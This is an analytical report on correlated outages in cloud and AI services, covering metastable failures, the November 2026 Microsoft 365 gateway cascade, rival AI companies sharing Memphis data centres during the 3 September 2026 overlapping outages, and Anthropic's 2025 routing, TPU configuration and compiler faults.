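### Failures that outlast their cause

The lease system stayed broken for almost two hours after the database came back, and nothing suggests it would have recovered by itself. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the problem is gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, drawing on years of running very large systems. According to the paper's abstract, such failures can occur without any hardware failure, configuration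 error or software bug, and the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

A metastable failure needs a trigger, such as a surge in traffic or a loss of machines, and a sustaining effect, which is a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded. The most familiar loop involves retries. When a request gets no answer within a set time, the client program usually sends it again, which helps if a message got lost but adds more load if the server is already overloaded.

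*The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives the example of a system that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. It runs comfortably until a short disruption slows it down. Clients time out and retry, so the system receives 280 original requests and 280 retries, or 560 a second. It can't keep up, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying after the disruption is over.

The same numbers show how far traffic must fall before the system recovers. If D is the number of original requests per second, and every request that times out is sent once more, the load is:

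- D while the system is healthy
- 2D while it is failing

A healthy system copes as long as D is below 300 requests a second. A failing one has a load of 2D, so it can catch up only if D falls below 150, a little over half the normal traffic. When D is between 150 and 300, the system can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what happened earlier. If clients retried three times, the load while failing would be 4D, and D would have to fall below 75. The calculation assumes that the server works as hard on a request whose sender has given up as on any other.

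*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reproduces this behaviour in a simulated server. A burst of traffic fills the queue. The queue is still full 600 seconds after the burst ends, and the server is doing almost no useful work.

How often metastable failures happen in practice is less certain. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, searched public incident reports from many organisations. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, it covered 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Retries helped sustain more than half of the incidents. Companies choose which outages to write up and how much to explain, so these numbers can't give a rate for cloud services in general, but they do show that metastable failures are common among the large outages that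 companies describe in detail.

Like retries, caches can create a loop. Many services keep recent answers in a cache, a fast store that spares the database repeated lookups. The same paper cites a Slack outage in February 2022, in which the cache stopped holding enough of the answers, the extra lookups overloaded the database, and the database then could not supply the data to refill the cache. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that earlier researchers sorted the loops into two groups, those that add work and those that reduce a system's capacity to do it. It argues that the usual definition is too narrow because some important metastable incidents don't involve overload at all.

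In the AWS outage, the lease system fits the definition of metastable failure much better than the DNS race, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* counts as an example. The lease system's trigger, the loss of DynamoDB, ended at 2:25 a.m., but expired attempts kept the system overloaded until engineers cleared the queues. The DNS record stayed empty because the software that should have refilled it was blocked, with no feedback loop involved.

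Brooker (2021), who writes a blog on large computer systems, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If so, engineers can borrow methods from those fields. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions under which a given service is vulnerable. Engineers must model the service first, however, and Bronson and colleagues had left open how to protect a system against metastable failures that nobody has anticipated.

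### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook and Exchange Online for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and file storage. Requests to these services pass through gateways, which are groups of servers that accept connections and forward them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft maintains two separate gateway systems of different design so that many services can switch between them if something breaks. Exchange Online used only one of them during the outage and could not switch.

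Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, attributes the outage to a Windows defect that existed only in the configuration these gateways used. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a fix written specifically for them. Engineers began rolling out the fix in July 2026, and it reached gateways worldwide over several weeks. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months.

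Three conditions then coincided on 12 November:

- Part of the gateway capacity, about 14 per cent, was out of service for planned maintenance.
- At 01:07 UTC an automatic system moved Teams traffic from the other gateway system to the one that served Exchange.
- About 15 hours later, traffic from North America reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says the gateways could normally handle all three together. In an earlier account on 16 November, Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, had attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated issue from the day before. The correction matters because maintenance happens regularly, so a similar combination was likely to recur, whereas an unexpected breakdown on the same day as a traffic shift would be bad luck.

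On 22 January 2026 an outage affected Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services for several hours. *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* (Hill, 2026) reported that Microsoft blamed high load and reduced capacity during maintenance, along with a fault at an outside network company.

### How the failure spread

The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. On a processor with more cores, more tasks run at once and more of them can be waiting for the same lock, so a newer, more powerful server can be affected more than an old one. Under heavy load, the contention used up the gateways' processing power and memory, and they stopped responding.

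Microsoft's load tests missed the fault because they used a different mix of traffic from the one the gateways received and ran mostly on older machines with fewer cores. Testing on weaker machines would normally be the cautious choice, because they usually reach their limits first. The July rollout was a test under real conditions, but the combination of load and missing capacity that occurred in November evidently did not arise during the rollout or the months that followed.

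Microsoft's traffic system responded to the first failures as designed, by sending users to servers that still worked. With 14 per cent of capacity missing, the remaining servers carried about 16 per cent more than usual if the load was evenly spread (1 divided by 0.86). Each new failure increased the load on the remaining servers, which made the defect more likely to affect them too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. If the rest had received all the traffic, evenly spread, each would have carried more than five times its normal load.

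The outage therefore combined a shared cause with a cascade. Every server had the same defect, and redirecting traffic triggered it in one server after another. Lamanna wrote that this took less than two hours. He described the 80 per cent as a share of the whole fleet, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, applies it to servers in North America.

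Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), a Japanese news report on Lamanna's account, explains that Microsoft divides the gateways into thousands of units of capacity, separated by region to keep a failure from spreading. Another fault disabled this separation, so traffic from failing servers went to healthy ones around the world. The partitions, like other standby equipment, were needed only in an emergency, so a fault in them could easily go unnoticed. This makes the coincidence less surprising than the title of Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) suggests.

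### Why recovery took almost a day

The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the final report. Engineers first suspected a surge in traffic, and it took them until 19:20 to conclude that the problem was the number of servers that had stopped.

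Restarting the servers did not help at first, because as each one came back, the waiting requests arrived all at once and knocked it out again. This resembles a metastable failure, since the outage lasted many hours beyond North America's traffic peak. However, the original defect was still present on every server, and ordinary load could also have triggered it again.

Microsoft has tools that quickly undo recent changes, but the faulty code was more than three months old, so engineers had to find it and then build a new update that restored the previous code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and return it to use. They worked through the servers in groups, and by 07:20 UTC on 13 November they had reversed the change on part of the capacity. A latent fault that gets through a staged rollout can go unnoticed until months of later changes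 have been added.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner because engineers could move them to the other gateway system, which was built differently and did not contain the defect. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. However, an earlier Teams failover between the same two systems had added to the load.

Microsoft found no business email that was permanently lost. A mail server that can't deliver a message keeps it and tries again later, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Most requests to a website or an AI model can't wait in a queue for a day, as email can.

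### Who else was affected

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain they affected hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community services, and some hospitals cancelled operations or returned to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about 7 billion dollars. The article doesn't include the method behind this estimate, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

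Two AI companies also reported errors in their connectors, which let an AI assistant read or search a user's data in another service. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that OpenAI's status page recorded elevated errors in its Microsoft 365 connector, and that mail, calendar and search tools in Anthropic's connector failed on many requests. When access to data fails in this way, an assistant can still run on its own company's servers and answer other questions normally, but be unable to find a user's next meeting. A company that used both assistants so that one could cover for the other would have found that neither could reliably read its email. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, also lost some features that depend on Exchange.

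Microsoft plans to shrink the groups of servers that can fail together, partition the gateways' capacity, change how Teams traffic responds to failures, and distribute traffic differently so that one failure doesn't cause the next. Some of the work runs into 2027 and some has no date, according to 365Fanatic.

Microsoft's gateways have failed across regions twice in just over a year, counting the Azure Front Door outage of October 2025. The Tech Portal's *Microsoft Azure and 365 back after global outage, thousands report access issues* (2025) listed users in India, Spain, Britain and the United States among those most affected in October. Because a shared gateway serves many regions, it can send traffic wherever there is room, but a fault in it can also reach customers whose own region is working.

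### Are availability zones independent?

Customers who want their services to keep running if a building is lost usually spread their servers over two or three availability zones. Suppose each zone is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, about nine hours a year. If the zones failed independently, all three would be down together for a billionth of the time, or about 0.03 seconds a year. The DynamoDB outage lasted 2 hours and 52 minutes and affected the region's customers whichever zones they used. If zones failed independently, that much joint downtime would take more than 300,000 years to accumulate.

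The comparison is a little unfair, because zones protect against physical damage and the DynamoDB fault was in software. The load-balancer trouble later the same morning is more relevant. Failover between zones treats a failed health check as a sign of trouble in that zone, so when the checks themselves went wrong, it removed working capacity. The zones had separate buildings and power but shared the system that decided which of them to use.

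Zones can also share a management service, and using extra zones does not protect against its failure. The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outage Redmond does the load balancing shuffle again* describes an incident at Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for American public bodies. An automatic process changed a security key by mistake, and the service customers use to manage all their Azure resources could no longer fetch the rules for who may use it.

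Providers divide cloud regions into zones to contain physical faults, and several such faults occurred in 2026. Drones struck AWS sites in the Gulf in March, cooling failed in Azure's West US 2 region in May, and a power failure hit Google's London region in October. A cooling or power fault in one building stays there if the neighbouring zone has its own cooling plant and power supply. Hot weather or a regional grid failure strains all the zones at once, and service then depends on whether each zone's backup equipment works.

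Attacks differ from accidents because attackers choose their targets. If an attack disables one site, a second may be likely to fail too when both belong to the same company and are within range of the same weapons. Placing buildings a few kilometres apart protects them well against a fire but poorly against an attacker who knows where they are. Estimates based on past fires and power cuts are therefore of little use for judging this risk, and customers who need protection from it would need a copy of their systems in a region that the same conflict does not threaten.

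Even a fault confined to one zone can cause trouble in the others. The Stack describes another incident, in which an emergency power-off system switched on unexpectedly in part of a data centre in West US 2 and cut power to some computing and storage racks. When racks fail, their work has to move elsewhere. If three zones share the load equally and one fails, each of the other two must carry one and a half times its former load, so none of the three can safely run above about 67 per cent of its capacity beforehand. To survive the loss of two, all three would have to stay below 33 per cent.

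Customers can avoid paying for that spare capacity by planning to start new servers in the surviving zones if one zone fails. The plan depends on the control plane, and on 20 October 2025 the control plane in Northern Virginia could not start servers reliably for about 14 hours. The surviving zones must also have room for the new servers while other customers who lost the same building are trying to start servers there too. Customers who already have enough servers running in each zone avoid both problems, but with three zones they pay all year for about 50 per cent more capacity than their normal traffic needs.

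## Rival AI services in the same data centres

A business can subscribe to a competitor's AI assistant as a backup for its main one. The backup protects against mistakes by the first company, but both assistants may run in the same data centre. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users. The makers of Claude and Grok both used data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, whose owner reported an outage there that morning.

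### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computers from at least six companies. The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* (2026) lists commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft, citing a Wall Street Journal report on the company's draft share prospectus. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion on chips at two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda.

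The sixth host, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is a direct competitor that makes the Grok models and belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). It planned to answer requests from Claude's Pro and Max subscribers there (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). A fault at the site could therefore affect ordinary users, unlike a fault at a site used only for training.

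SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok, with delays and mismatched chips when it connected the site to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, wrote that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Anthropic also took capacity in Colossus 2, so a fault there could affect both Claude and Grok. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic's funding announcement listed both sites. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) named Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, as the newer site's users.

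Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, a rival, partly because its other hosts can't supply enough. It said in its draft prospectus that it had difficulty getting capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly treat it as a competitor, according to National Herald's *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion first-half loss, largely from accounting charges* (2026). The SpaceXAI agreements have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the agreed capacity, which it expected to happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of about $0.9 billion a month. SpaceXAI's sites may therefore supply more of Claude's computing now than the totals suggest, although prices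 differ between hosts and the payments to Amazon may rise over time.

Google hosts Anthropic and also rents chips from SpaceXAI. It agreed to take about 110,000 of them starting in October 2026, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026). Meta has a very large site of its own, Hyperion in Louisiana. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depends on at least one outside company. When its services returned errors on 23 July 2026, it was working on the problem with an unnamed "downstream infrastructure provider", according to University of Colorado OIT's *Service Restored* (2026), a notice to staff and students.

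| Company and AI service | Known sources of computing | Rivals known to use the same host |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda, SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Google |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Its own sites in and around Memphis | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI |
| Google (Gemini) | Its own data centres; SpaceXAI from October 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| Meta | Its own sites, including Hyperion | None identified |
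| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | At least one outside provider, unnamed | Unknown |

The table lists companies, but sharing a company matters less than sharing a building. Claude and Gemini could both run on Google's machines in different regions, so that a power cut in one region would affect only one of them. A defect in Google's worldwide quota system, like the one in June 2025, could affect both. None of the agreements publicly specifies which models run in which building, so outsiders usually have to infer it.

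A host can also deliberately withdraw its computers. Musk reserved the right to take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. That is enough time to move some work elsewhere if other hosts have room, whereas a power failure happens without warning.

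### What happened on 3 September 2026

Most of the outage times come from the companies' status pages and statements. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected this information on the day of the outages and the day after.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin on several Claude models |
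| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 7:43 | A routing error at OpenAI cuts some users off from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex |
| About 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error; a further period of errors follows |
| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 10:05 | Grok recovers |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the three timelines and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That is the time from 7:43 to 9:16, so it counts OpenAI as impaired throughout, even though OpenAI fixed its routing error at about 8:17. If we count only the routing error, the overlap is 34 minutes. The true figure lies between the two and depends on when OpenAI's later errors began.

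SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation, blaming an outage at its Memphis computing centre. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic called its trouble an "infrastructure issue" and did not identify an outside provider, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. In comments to WIRED, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an external source for the problems.

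The large cloud providers are unlikely to have been the common factor. ITPro found no reported downtime at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. Some people also complained about Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an incident, and its service history listed none for Gemini that day.

### Did Claude and Grok share a fault?

The two outages began seven minutes apart, and both companies used machines in Memphis that had the same owner. A loss of capacity there would also explain why the errors affected only some Claude models, since Anthropic could still use its other hosts. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a third-party copy of Anthropic's incident record, mentions "overloaded" errors, which users would see if too few machines remained. But that detail comes from a machine-written summary, and a surge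 in demand would produce the same message.

About a week later, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* (杨), a Chinese article relaying reporting by The Information, gave a more detailed account. It reports that construction work accidentally affected a power line and caused the outage, and it names Anthropic and Google among the customers indirectly affected. Heffernan dates Google's rental from October, so either Google had access to some machines early or the account is wrong on that point. This account is the best evidence that Claude's trouble came from Memphis, but it is second-hand and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

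There are reasons to doubt that the two services shared a fault. Anthropic also uses the word "infrastructure" for faults in its own systems. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed errors on 26 and 27 March to a slow network "within our infrastructure", which disrupted communication between parts of the company's serving stack. Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which may be because Anthropic moved requests to its other hosts or because the two services had separate faults.

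Anthropic had rented the whole of Colossus 1, so a failure confined to that site should have left Grok running unless Grok still depended on something there. Both companies used Colossus 2, so it is the likelier source of a joint failure. SpaceXAI blamed only its "Memphis compute center", which could mean either site.

SpaceXAI's East and West interfaces for developers both failed, along with Grok's website and mobile apps, according to Xinhua. Both interfaces evidently depended on Memphis that morning, although their names would normally suggest some geographic separation. Memphis was therefore a single point of failure for Grok.

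SpaceX built quickly, and a secondhand account describes how this made its data centres less reliable. Unnamed people familiar with the data centres said the first two opened with only a fraction of the redundancy found at other large cloud companies, so one broken piece of equipment could stop a whole cluster. Early on, repeated power cuts forced researchers to pause projects for hours, and they lost some training progress. After the September outage, the people said, new managers were adding backup power and cooling and requiring more thorough tests before a site opened, although this would slow construction.

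A transmission line fault need not take a data centre down. In July 2026 a fault in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, made the data centres switch to emergency power. Demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost at once, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). Losing so much demand is a problem for the grid operator.

Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that Colossus 2 gained a connection to the public grid around the start of December 2026, with large batteries on site. Musk claims that the connection adds almost a gigawatt. SpaceX is expected to use the new power for two more buildings, which would raise the site from about 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, so that power would not be in reserve if the existing supply failed. The connection would provide redundancy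 if the site kept its existing load and could run on either the grid or its own supply.

### Did users move to ChatGPT and overload it?

Some people on X suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. That would be a cascade, like the one among Microsoft's gateways. OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, which fits this explanation.

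OpenAI's explanation fits less well with the idea that displaced users caused its failure. It described a routing error, in which requests went to the wrong place or could not find a path, and that is a different problem from a lack of capacity. Its fix also took effect while Claude and Grok were both still failing. If displaced users had been the whole cause, the extra load should have continued until at least 9:16. A surge might still have triggered an existing routing fault, and OpenAI's later errors might have come from extra load. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its request counts for that morning, but without them the idea is a conjecture.

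Ordinary mistakes can produce the same symptoms. OpenAI attributed another outage to a configuration update that introduced routing changes incompatible with the installed version of an internal service, not to an outage at another company. ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface suffered errors in two separate periods before OpenAI restored them.

### How likely is a coincidence?

If three services are each impaired 1 per cent of the time, and their impairments are independent, all three are impaired at once for one millionth of the time (0.01³), or about 32 seconds a year. At that rate, the overlap on 3 September, which lasted between 34 and 93 minutes, would take roughly 65 to 180 years to accumulate.

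This comparison is a little misleading, because outages come in blocks. Most years would have no triple overlap, and an occasional year would have a long one. To estimate how often that happens, suppose each service has n outages a year, all lasting d hours, and let T be the 8,760 hours in a year:

expected triple overlaps a year = 3n³d²/T²

If each outage lasts 2 hours, an impairment rate of 1 per cent means about 44 outages a year for each service. The formula then gives 0.013 triple overlaps a year, or one about every 76 years, with an average length of 40 minutes. But there are more than three large AI services, and an overlap among any three of them would have made the news. Five services form ten different groups of three, so at the same rates a triple overlap would happen about every 8 years.

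The result depends strongly on the rate, because the overlap grows with its cube.

| Each service impaired | Expected triple overlap in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent of the time | 4 seconds |
| 1 per cent | 32 seconds |
| 2 per cent | 4 minutes |
| 5 per cent | 66 minutes |

Claude's incident records give a minimum for one of the three rates. The six incidents below lasted about 18 hours in total, or 0.5 per cent of the time between 26 March and 3 September 2026. The list isn't complete, so at least one Claude model was impaired for longer than that. The figures come from Anthropic's March note and *Elevated errors across models* (2026), and from third-party copies of other status records: Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* and *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

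| Claude incident, 2026 | Pacific time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 March | Overnight, until 9:30 a.m. | 9 h 47 min on the status record |
| 11 June | 9:42 to 10:03 a.m. | 21 min |
| 16 June | 10:23 a.m. to 12:20 p.m. | 1 h 57 min |
| 23–24 August | 9:50 p.m. to 12:36 a.m. | 2 h 46 min |
| 3 September, several models | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | 2 h 53 min |
| 3 September, Sonnet 5 only | Not given | 22 min |

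The calculation also assumes that outages are spread evenly over the day and week. Demand for AI services is probably uneven, because many people use them at work. Heavy load can trigger latent faults, as it did in Microsoft's gateways. Engineers also tend to make changes during working hours. Services that share no computers can therefore fail at similar times because their customers and staff keep similar hours. The errors on Claude began on 3 September at 9:23 a.m. New York time, when many offices were opening.

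In the extreme case where every outage falls within the 40 working hours of a 168-hour week, a service impaired 1 per cent of the time overall is impaired 4.2 per cent of the time during those hours. The expected time when three services are impaired at once rises by a factor of (168/40)², or about 18, to roughly 9 minutes a year. With two-hour outages, such an overlap happens about once in 4 years instead of once in 76. Real outages are less concentrated. Two of the six Claude incidents began at night on the Pacific coast, and so did the OpenAI outage that followed the configuration update.

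The three explanations can also be combined. If a fault in Memphis affected both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's trouble has to be a coincidence. Claude and Grok were both impaired for 2 hours and 46 minutes. With 44 two-hour OpenAI outages a year, the chance of one overlapping that window is about 2.4 per cent if they are spread evenly, and about 10 per cent if they all fall in working hours. An unrelated fault that day would not be remarkable in any case, since OpenAI had logged errors in another part of ChatGPT less than 15 hours earlier, according to Pingoru's *ChatGPT Work Mode High Error Rates* (2026).

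The most likely explanation for the morning's failures is a fault in Memphis plus an ordinary failure at OpenAI. This requires one modest coincidence and matches what SpaceXAI and OpenAI said about their own systems. Three unrelated failures would be a larger coincidence, though working hours make it less unlikely than the 32 seconds suggest.

### What status pages measure

These estimates rest on records that the companies write about themselves, and the records don't measure failure consistently. The incident of 11 June lasted 21 minutes, but Anthropic posted its first notice 12 minutes after the errors began and its last 53 minutes after they ended. Using the time between those posts as the repair time would give 62 minutes, about three times the actual duration.

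Accounts of the same incident can also disagree. For 3 September, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists three affected Claude models, while IsDown's machine-written summary adds several older ones. ITPro reports that OpenAI marked its incident resolved at 9:15, but Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives 9:55 Pacific time.

A service can also keep running during an incident. During the 16 June incident, about 10 per cent of requests to the affected Claude models failed. Many notices give no error rate. OpenAI listed 18 affected components on 23 July, and BTW Media pointed out that such a count can't be converted into a number of users or failed requests. A rate of 1 per cent in the coincidence calculation may therefore represent a year of mostly minor trouble, in which many users would not have noticed an overlap.

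Companies also decide what to report. When people complained about Gemini on 3 September, Google may have had no outage, or one it considered too small to list. Status pages don't normally name the building where a model runs, so a customer who subscribes to Claude and Grok could check both pages and find no sign that the two services depend on the same site. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess how likely such an overlap is to recur when its cause is unclear.

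## Serving software and model updates shared by all users

Two AI services in different buildings can run the same software, and customers of the same service share nearly all of its software. Faults in this software often make a service's answers worse without stopping it, so they can last for weeks. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three such faults at once.

### The path of one request

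When a shopper asks a shop's AI assistant a question, the shop's program may send it first to a gateway, which forwards requests to AI companies. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs one common way to call many companies' models. Developers and automated systems install it about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI (the Python Package Index), the public library from which Python programmers download software. Many automated systems reinstall a package every time they run, so LiteLLM must have far fewer users than that.

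At the AI company, a router picks a machine for the request and sometimes a model too. GPT-5 in ChatGPT consists of several models behind a single router, which switches to deeper reasoning when a question seems to need it (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, soon after the launch, this switching failed for part of a day. The models had not changed, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025).

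The chosen machine runs inference software, also called an inference engine. Many operators use the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security, which sells protection for such software, copied a list of 24 SGLang adopters from the project's own page. The list includes xAI, Cursor, LinkedIn, Nvidia and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. However, a cloud company might be listed because it offers SGLang to customers, even if its own AI products use another engine.

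Below the engine, a compiler translates the calculations into instructions for the chip, and a driver lets the operating system control the chip. Both usually come from the chip's maker, so everyone who runs models on Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia's driver, though not necessarily on the same version. Anthropic spreads this risk by running Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

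The last two layers are the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the system prompt (the instructions the operator places before each conversation). Everyone who uses the same version of a model shares its weights. A product's system prompt reaches only that product's users, but can affect several models at once if the product offers a choice of models.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

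The first of Anthropic's three faults was in the router. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens, meaning it could take into account a million words or parts of words at once. From 5 August the router mistakenly sent some short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

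About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A low error rate can affect many people when each sends many requests. If each request had independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have had a 30 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). In practice the errors came in clusters, because Anthropic's routers usually sent later messages in a conversation to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get a series of poor answers.

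The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some of its TPU servers. A change meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. According to Anthropic's status notice, which Willison quoted, a rollout of the inference stack caused the trouble with Opus 4.1, which lasted 56.5 hours.

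The third fault was a latent bug in Google's TPU compiler. To write each token, the software calculates a probability for every candidate and picks one at random, usually from the most likely ones. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so its probabilities are spread over many chips and have to be compared across them to find the highest.

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the work to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step treats the two tokens as equal while a 32-bit step ranks the second higher. When steps rank tokens differently, the software can drop the most probable one. Engineers added a workaround for the case they had found.

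In late August 2025 Anthropic corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second defect. The software found the most likely tokens with a fast approximate method that returned completely wrong results for some combinations of settings. Anthropic confirmed that the defect affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

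### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic tests its changes by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, having engineers try the model by hand, and sending each change to a small group of servers first. But Claude's test scores hardly changed, because it often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The routing error would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of benchmark questions correctly, but only 70 per cent when questions go to the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of questions are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is less than one extra wrong answer, while chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about 13. The benchmark would need about a million questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. Even at the worst hour's rate of 16 per cent,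 the model would lose only 16 correct answers in 1,000, not much more than the typical chance variation.

A benchmark of any size will miss a routing error if its requests don't pass through the live router. Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software.

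Engineers could instead rely on users' complaints, but these were hard to interpret. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The compiler fault depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. When complaints surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

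### How several kinds of chip helped and hindered

Using three kinds of chip limited the damage from the second and third faults, which were specific to TPUs and would not have affected Claude models running on Nvidia or Trainium chips. Anthropic did not publish the share of its requests that ran on TPUs, so the number of people this protected is unknown.

Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI were also unaffected by either fault. Anthropic had installed the faulty changes only on its own service, which might be enough to explain this. The chips may not have been the reason in their case, since Google makes TPUs and could be using them for Vertex AI.

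The routing error reached all three services. It peaked at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service and 0.18 per cent on Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI.

This variety slowed the diagnosis. Each fault had different symptoms, and its frequency depended on the service, so the complaints seemed to reflect random variation in quality. If Anthropic had used only TPUs, the two TPU faults could have affected more requests, but engineers might have noticed a pattern sooner.

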